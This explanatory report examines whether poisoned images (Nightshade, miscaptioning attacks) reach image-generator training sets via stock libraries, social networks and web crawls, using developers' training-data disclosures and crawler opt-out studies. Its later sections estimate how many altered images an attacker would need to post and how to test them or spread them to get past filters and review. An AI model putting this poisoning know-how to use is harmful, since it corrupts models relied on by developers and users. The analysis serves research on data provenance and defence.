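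An image that fails Shutterstock's quality check can still become training data. Under the company's *Photo and Video Quality Requirements*, if a picture meets the legal, compliance and metadata rules but falls short on quality, reviewers accept it solely for data licensing, unless the fault is egregious, in which case they reject it. The quality rules cover excessive noise, compression artefacts and abrupt colour changes, and a visible Nightshade alteration could resemble any of these. A reviewer might therefore withhold a visibly altered picture from designers but pass it to companies that train models.

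Shutterstock introduced this route in June 2023. Its *Content Publishing Standards and Policy Updates* describes the route as a new home for content that reviewers would previously have rejected. The policy makes sense for ordinary faults, because a model that has to recognise blurred street signs needs blurred photographs. But it also means that the main library's quality standard doesn't apply to all the training data. Developers can still filter a dataset after buying it.

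Stock review could make miscaptioning attacks easier to catch. Suppose an attacker uploads a photograph of a statue, altered so that a captioner describes a cat. If the attacker titles it as a statue, the title will contradict the caption, and a developer could compare the two and discard the image. If the attacker titles it as a cat, a human reviewer should notice the mistake. Scraped images don't have this safeguard, because an attacker can put any alt text beside them. However, none of these companies describes comparing titles with captions, and a developer who discards contributors' titles before captioning can't do so.

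### AI-generated images in Firefly's training data

Adobe's early Firefly training shows that unexpected material can enter a licensed collection. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (April 2024) reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI-generated images, including some from competing image generators. Adobe had promoted Firefly as safer than competitors such as Midjourney, which learned from scraped pictures, but had never made clear that Firefly had trained on images from those competitors' models.

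AI-generated images made up about 5% of Firefly's training data. The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* traces that figure to statements in Adobe's Discord group, while Shibu's *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* attributes it to Adobe's response to Bloomberg's report. Both articles rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so they don't independently confirm the figure.

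The images came from Adobe Stock, where contributors had uploaded them for sale. An Adobe spokesperson replied that the company rigorously moderates every image submitted to Adobe Stock, including AI-generated ones, to keep out copyrighted content, trademarks, recognisable characters, logos and artists' names. The Decoder wrote that Adobe was technically correct to say it had trained Firefly only on material from its own stock database, but was not fully transparent about the AI-generated share. The Decoder also noted that the reports contradicted Adobe's claim to train only on public-domain content and content it owns the rights to.

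The case shows that a picture's licence is little evidence of how it was made, and that outsiders can supply a sizeable share of a licensed training set. The AI-generated images made up 5% of Adobe's, 50 times the share of poison for one concept in the from-scratch experiments. But the case doesn't show that a disguised poisoned image would get past review, because Adobe Stock openly accepted AI-generated work and Adobe didn't exclude it from the training data.

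Adobe has continued to consider generative AI content for training. The bonus it paid in September 2026 covered such content considered in the 12 months to June. Contributors must now label AI-generated images, and Adobe may refuse any that they mislabel. Generators make it easy to produce hundreds of different pictures of one subject, which would help an attacker avoid Adobe's rule against near-identical uploads. The attacker would still need to alter each picture and get it accepted.

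### Does a smaller collection make poison more powerful?

A smaller collection usually has fewer clean images of each concept, so the same number of poisoned images makes up a larger share. No study has measured this in a licensed collection, so the estimates below are inferred from other results. They use the 2% ratio of Nightshade images to clean ones from Shan and colleagues' tests on models trained from scratch, and assume that "dragon" and "alien" are as common in a licensed collection as in LAION-Aesthetic.

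| Training set | Images | Nightshade images needed, "dragon" | Nightshade images needed, "alien" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F Lite | 80 million | 1,700 | 190 |
| FIBO | 479 million | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| WeLM-Image, after filtering | 600 million | 12,500 | 1,400 |
| Firefly Image Model 5 | 1 billion | 21,000 | 2,400 |

An attack on "alien" in F Lite might need fewer than 200 images, which one prolific contributor could upload. The same attack on Firefly would take more than ten times as many. But dragons and aliens may be much more or less common in stock libraries than on the web, and the poisoned images would have to pass review and reach the training set.

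Licensed collections aren't always smaller. Firefly's contains more images than Tencent kept for WeLM-Image, so it doesn't share F Lite's disadvantage in size. Even for F Lite, review may matter more than size. If reviewers refused nine out of ten altered images, the attacker would need to submit about 1,900 pictures of aliens from a traceable account, and the refusals alone might lead to an investigation.

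### Mixing licensed and open sources

Some developers mix licensed images with images from the web. Tencent's raw pool for *WeLM-Image* combined internal data, internet data, public datasets and licensed datasets. The description doesn't give each source's share, so an outsider can't tell how much of the pool anyone reviewed before Tencent collected it.

An attacker can still poison a training set that mixes licensed and web images by posting poisoned images on the web, but the licensed images help by adding clean examples. Suppose a developer has 100,000 clean dog pictures from the web, and an attacker using Nightshade needs 2,000 poisoned ones to succeed. If the ratio of poisoned to clean images determines success, adding another 100,000 clean dog pictures from a stock library would raise the number the attacker needs to about 4,000.

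Tencent's records usually let it select and export a subset of its images by source within half a day. A developer with such a system could train on web images first and save licensed ones for the final stages, where a small number of images has more influence. If it found poisoned images, it could also drop the affected source without rebuilding the whole dataset.

MONET, by contrast, excludes stock photographs. Aubin and colleagues removed 2.42 million images, about 2% of those left at that stage, because they came from blocked domains including Shutterstock, Getty, Freepik, Dreamstime and Unsplash. The filter reduces the number of images from providers known to restrict reuse, but the researchers stress that it doesn't establish legal clearance for the rest.

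The block also removes some images that professional reviewers may have checked. This probably has little effect on poisoning, because a web crawl contains few such images and copies on other websites can remain. About 62% of the finished dataset comes from LAION and COYO, two collections of crawled images, and another 18% from Flickr. MONET's open licence does not provide the identity checks or human review that a stock library does.

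## Do images that artists post online still reach training sets?

Images that artists post online still reach training sets. Microsoft, Meta and Midjourney disclosed in 2026 that they train image generators on pictures from the public web or from their own social networks. They were still collecting pictures two years after Nightshade's release, so altered artworks could be among them. But none of them lists the websites it crawled, so an artist can't check whether a particular picture was included. Nobody outside these companies knows what share of artists' posts they collect.

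### When the host trains its own model

Meta already stores the pictures people post on Instagram and Facebook, so it doesn't have to search the web for them. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its image generator, Muse Image, lists publicly shared posts from both networks among the training data. Meta also used crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and download what they find. Its data collection ran until April 2026.

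According to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Meta announced that it would train AI on all public information from users' profiles, including old photos and captions. A post counts as public unless the user has restricted who can see it. Meta says it uses only posts by adults.

Users can object, but this affects only future training, because no current method can remove a picture's influence from a finished model. An illustrator who objects now may already have had years of work used to train an earlier model. Restricting who can see the account would keep new pictures out of the public category, but would also hide them from potential clients.

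In July 2026, Meta launched a feature that let people generate images from public Instagram photos without the owners' explicit consent. It withdrew the feature within days after a backlash (OECD, *Meta Withdraws AI Tool Over Instagram Photo Privacy Backlash*, 2026). There is no sign that Meta also stopped training on public posts.

Someone trying to poison Muse Image can post pictures publicly on Instagram, where no crawler has to find them. But Meta doesn't disclose what share of posts it trains on, or whether it trains the generator on the captions that users write. Meta can also trace each picture to an account, which would help it remove an attacker's other images once it found one.

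The web crawl for Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-2.5 was "skewed towards a handful of large social platforms and hosts", according to the company's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026). Microsoft doesn't name the platforms or hosts. An artist who posts on such a platform has little say over which crawlers it admits.

### Can artists keep crawlers out?

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should avoid. The rules can apply to all crawlers or only to named ones, so an owner can allow Google's search crawler but disallow GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. Nothing enforces these rules, so they work only if the crawler's operator chooses to follow them.

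For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, many wanted to use it against AI crawlers, although most didn't trust AI companies to comply. Individual artists often lacked the technical means to change the file.

Someone else may therefore decide for artists whether to block AI crawlers. The website builder Squarespace offers its customers an option to block them. One study cited in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) estimates that content management systems or search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files. A default setting may have blocked or allowed AI crawlers on an artist's site without the artist ever opening the file.

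Large sites restrict crawlers much more often than small ones. Longpre and colleagues, cited in the same paper, examined the domains behind three AI training collections and found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. These weren't artists' sites, but the gap suggests that a small portfolio site is more likely to allow crawlers than a major publisher's site.

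*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) measures the same thing for images. It checks the robots.txt files of the 50 largest domains in a web-scraped collection of captioned images. Those domains accounted for 11.6 million image-caption pairs. The table combines the paper's counts with tests in which Liu and colleagues watched how crawlers behaved on websites the team controlled.

| Name in robots.txt | Purpose | Share of image-caption pairs whose site bars it completely | Obeyed robots.txt when tested? |
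|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training data for OpenAI | 47% | Yes |
| CCBot | Common Crawl's public archive | 27% | Yes |
| Bytespider | Training data for ByteDance | 23% | No |
| ClaudeBot | Training data for Anthropic | 19% | Yes |
| Google-Extended | Refuses AI training by Google | 16% | Not a separate crawler |
| Googlebot-Image | Google's image search | 0% | Not tested |

The shares count only rules that name the crawler. Including rules addressed to all other crawlers could raise the shares slightly, but those rules barred everything for less than 2% of the pairs.

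The refusals show that owners of sites with millions of pictures object to at least one AI crawler, but not that the blocking worked, because these pictures were already in the collection when the researchers read the files. None of those sites completely barred Google's image search, probably because their owners want people to find the pictures.

Some opt-outs conflict with that wish to be found. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a rule meant to prevent training can also remove a site from search results. Microsoft's Bingbot, for example, collects pages for both search and model training. Bing honours certain tags that give site owners finer control over how it uses their content, but someone who posts on a social network can't add them to its pages.

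### Which crawlers obey?

Liu and colleagues studied 24 names and could observe the behaviour of eight. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, while ByteDance's Bytespider ignored it. Most of the others never visited the test sites.

Even if known crawlers behave well, an operator can pass its own crawler off as one of them. A study cited in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found only moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some violations to impersonation. A site can detect some impostors when a company publishes its crawler's internet addresses, but not every company does.

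Active blocking is stronger because the site refuses to send the page. A service such as Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors, tries to recognise crawlers, and can send them an error or a test that only people should pass. Liu and colleagues found that such services gave better protection, but that their lists of AI crawlers were incomplete and the services couldn't stop training by Google, Meta or the data company Webz.io. Google and Webz.io let owners refuse training through a special name in robots.txt, but no crawler uses that name, so a blocking service can't use it to identify visitors.

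Several newer signals are meant specifically for AI. The art-sharing site DeviantArt proposed the "noai" and "noimageai" tags, which a site can add to its pages. Liu and colleagues checked 10,000 leading websites and found "noai" on 17 and "noimageai" on 16. Another signal, ai.txt, applies when a developer downloads an image. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, an artist could therefore refuse even after the list was published. But like robots.txt, ai.txt works only if the developer checks it.

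All these methods protect a picture only at a particular location. If a fan copies a painting from the artist's blocked website to an open forum, the forum's rules apply to the copy.

### What do developers disclose?

The EU rule requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a summary should include the names of crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of domains scraped. Small and medium-sized companies have to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

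Developers have been much less specific in practice. The table below covers three summaries besides Meta's, including Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for FLUX 3.

| Developer and model | Images | Source of web images | Websites named | Opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
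| Microsoft, MAI-Image-2.5 | More than 1 billion | Bingbot, February 2024 to May 2026 | Wikipedia, as a public dataset; none for the crawl | Follows robots.txt and some page tags |
| Meta, Muse Image | No image count | Instagram, Facebook, public datasets and crawling, to April 2026 | Its own two networks | Refers readers to its developer pages |
| Midjourney, V8 family | More than 1 billion | Crawling since 2023, public datasets | None, only endings such as .com and .org | Followed robots.txt "where appropriate" |
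| Black Forest Labs, FLUX 3 | More than 1 billion | Public datasets and confidential third-party collections; no crawling by or for the company | None for images | Left to the suppliers |

Midjourney's summary is the most direct evidence about art. Its training data includes "visual art works" and illustrations as well as photographs, and the company was still crawling in 2026. But Midjourney withholds its crawlers' names, citing confidential agreements, so artists can't block them by name in robots.txt. They would have to block every crawler the file doesn't name, which might also exclude useful ones.

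Black Forest Labs' answer about crawling doesn't explain where its suppliers got their pictures. Those suppliers may have crawled the web before any developer bought their image collections. The summary's only detail on this is that they use various measures to comply with the law. An artist's opt-out is therefore effective only if these suppliers honor it, and the artist doesn't know who they are.

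OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that it trained the underlying models partly on information publicly available on the internet. That fits the older pattern, in which nine of the ten documented generators used internet images, but it doesn't show how many artworks OpenAI used or where it found them. Adobe and Getty Images rely mainly or entirely on licensed and other cleared collections, so most personal portfolios don't enter their training sets.

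California's AB 2013 requires separate documentation, but the published examples are shorter. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) confirms that the company uses content crawled from the public web and describes its training data as billions of images, texts and audiovisual items. It says data collection began in 2022, a year before the crawling period in the EU summary. Both dates can be correct if Midjourney obtained its first data without crawling.

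Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) lists data acquired privately from third parties, data from users and contractors, and synthetic data. It doesn't mention the public datasets in the company's EU summary, although the list may be incomplete. Neither California document names a website.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades the EU summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled. Adobe names Flickr, but it didn't crawl the site.

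The group later raised its count to 80 summaries and listed 46 models that it believes still need one. Its index, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes summaries for image generators from Adobe, Bria, Black Forest Labs, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney and OpenAI. It lists summaries as missing for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Imagen 4 Fast, and for several versions of FLUX.2. Midjourney received a D for transparency. Bria, which trains on licensed pictures, received a B+ and the highest grade for usefulness.

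Developers are also asked to explain in the summaries how they respect EU copyright law, which lets rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining. Microsoft and Black Forest Labs have signed a code of practice that includes commitments to respect those reservations, but Meta and Midjourney haven't. The law applies whether or not a company has signed, and signing doesn't prove that it honours every opt-out.

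### From the crawl to the training set

A picture that has been crawled may still not reach a training set. The developer may remove it as a duplicate, reject it for its quality, or drop it because the site has opted out. Microsoft says that it filters crawled data by robots.txt when it accesses the data for training, so an opt-out made after the crawl might still keep the picture out if it comes before Microsoft builds the training set.

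When developers remove duplicates from training data, it can work against artists who alter pictures they have already posted. Suppose an illustrator posted a painting in 2021 and replaced it with a Nightshade version in 2025. A developer may already have the original, or may find a copy on another website. A program that detects near-identical pictures would probably match the two and keep only one. If it keeps the original, the alteration has no effect. Protection tools therefore help most with work that has never appeared online unaltered.

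Artists often put a signature or logo across a picture to discourage copying, and Microsoft's filters for MAI-Image-2.5 check for watermarks. If the filter rejects the picture, that suits an artist who only wants to stay out of the training set, but it also keeps a poisoned image from reaching the model.

Tencent's filters for *WeLM-Image* kept 12% of raw images, an average across many kinds of picture. None of the disclosures gives a separate rate for art or for images from social networks.

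### Does an alteration survive the upload?

Social networks often shrink and compress pictures before showing them. A crawler downloads this processed copy rather than the file the artist uploaded. The effect of this processing matters because Microsoft's crawl relied heavily on large platforms.

No researchers appear to have published a test in which they uploaded altered pictures to the main platforms, downloaded the processed copies and trained a generator on them. Nightshade's developers, a team at the University of Chicago, say its effect survives compression and cropping. In their user guide, they advise artists to finish any resizing or watermarking before running the tool for best results, but they allow JPEG compression afterwards. An artist can follow this advice by exporting a picture at the size the platform displays, so that the platform is less likely to shrink it again.

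Miscaptioning attacks may be more fragile. JPEG compression stopped the basic attack by Wu and colleagues, so a platform that compresses uploads might also stop it by accident, although most images adapted to withstand compression would probably still work. However, the researchers applied the compression themselves. A platform may use different settings and also resize the picture, so an attacker would have to test the images on each platform.

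An attacker can easily check this for a single captioner by uploading an altered picture, downloading the platform's copy and captioning it with a public model. Checking a feature-space poison takes far more work, because the caption should remain correct and the damage appears only after someone trains a generator.

### How many artists use Glaze and Nightshade?

Ben Zhao, who co-leads the project behind both tools, told Scientific American that hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded and begun using Nightshade (*Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*).

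Glaze's makers still maintain it. The project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offers version 2.2, which supports newer Nvidia graphics cards, but gives no count of current users or altered pictures. Glaze and Nightshade together had nearly nine million downloads by mid-2025, but that figure overstates how many people have tried to poison a model, because Glaze only protects an artist's style.

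Even an exact count of Nightshade downloads wouldn't show how many altered images developers have collected. One person may download several versions, try the program once and give up, or use it on hundreds of pictures. Some altered pictures stay on private accounts, and others are on websites that no developer visits. But one altered picture can appear on many sites if other people share it.

The illustrator Mignon Zakuga told Scientific American that treating one image with these tools can take hours, and that the changes are sometimes visible, especially to the artist. Zakuga runs each work through Nightshade and then Glaze, the order the tools' makers recommend. The makers also warn that the two programs interfere with each other somewhat, so a picture treated with both may be a weaker poison than one treated with Nightshade alone.

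The guide also discourages artists from announcing that a picture carries Nightshade, because a developer could use the label to filter the picture out. Outsiders therefore can't count altered pictures by searching for posts that mention the tool. Researchers could get a better estimate by running a detector such as LightShed on a large sample of recent art posts. A developer could also run the detector on its own collection to estimate how many altered pictures it contains, a figure outsiders don't have.

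### How many altered images would an attacker have to post?

A rough estimate for a miscaptioning attack multiplies the chances at each step:

N = P / (c · f · m)

Here N is the number of altered images the attacker posts, P is the number of poisons needed in the training set, c is the share of the posted images that the developer collects, f is the share of those that pass the filters, and m is the miscaptioning rate.

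Take P as 25, the smallest dose that worked in the fine-tuning tests, f as Tencent's 12%, and m as the 45% measured on Google's captioning service. The remaining figure, c, has no evidence behind it. Assume that the developer collects 1% of the altered images. Then

N = 25 / (0.01 × 0.12 × 0.45) ≈ 46,000

So the attacker would post about 46,000 images to corrupt one concept. Of these, about 460 would reach the developer, 55 would pass the filters and 25 would receive the false caption.

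The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only the assumptions listed in it. The last two rows use the earlier estimates for the concept "alien", which are based on the ratio of false to clean images.

| Assumption | Images to post |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 46,000 |
| Developer collects 0.1% | 460,000 |
| Developer collects 10% | 4,600 |
| Half of the images pass the filters | 11,000 |
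| Attacker tests the images first and posts only those that fool the captioner | 21,000 |
| 4,700 poisons needed, for "alien" among 88 million training images | 8.7 million |
| 42,000 poisons needed, for "alien" among 800 million training images | 78 million |

The starting estimate is probably too low for a large model. The dose of 25 comes from a fine-tuning set of 12,500 pairs, while the 12% comes from a pipeline that kept 600 million images. If a developer picked 12,500 images at random from a pool that size, the sample would contain almost none of the attacker's images. The estimate better fits the narrower case of a developer who updates a model on a small batch of newly collected pictures and uses everything that passes the filters.

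The estimate that 46,000 posts would yield 25 poisons is also only an average. If each image had an independent chance of being collected, that many posts would fall short nearly half the time, and the attacker would need about 62,500 for a 95% chance of reaching 25. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a crawler tends to take many pictures from one website and none from another. Someone who puts all 46,000 images on a single site may have thousands collected or none. Spreading them over several large platforms would make the outcome more predictable, but would require many accounts or attract attention.

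The same calculation applies to Nightshade, but without the miscaptioning rate, because Nightshade images need accurate captions. At the 2% ratio from the from-scratch tests, poisoning "alien" in a filtered set of 600 million images takes about 1,400 Nightshade images. At the same rates of 1% and 12%, artists would have to post about 1.2 million altered pictures of aliens, or about 10 million of dragons to poison "dragon". If the developer used a good Nightshade detector, artists would have to post far more.

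Thousands of artists could share that work without knowing one another. According to the University of Chicago guide, Nightshade works best when it alters every picture of a concept in the same direction, for example by making all cars resemble cows, so artists who tag their pictures "car" can contribute to the same attack. But people draw many different things, and a picture tagged "castle" does little for an attack on "car". If the subjects of altered pictures were as varied as those of clean ones, reaching the 2% ratio for most concepts would take about 12 million Nightshade images in that training set. Artists would need far fewer if they concentrated on a rare subject that many of them draw.
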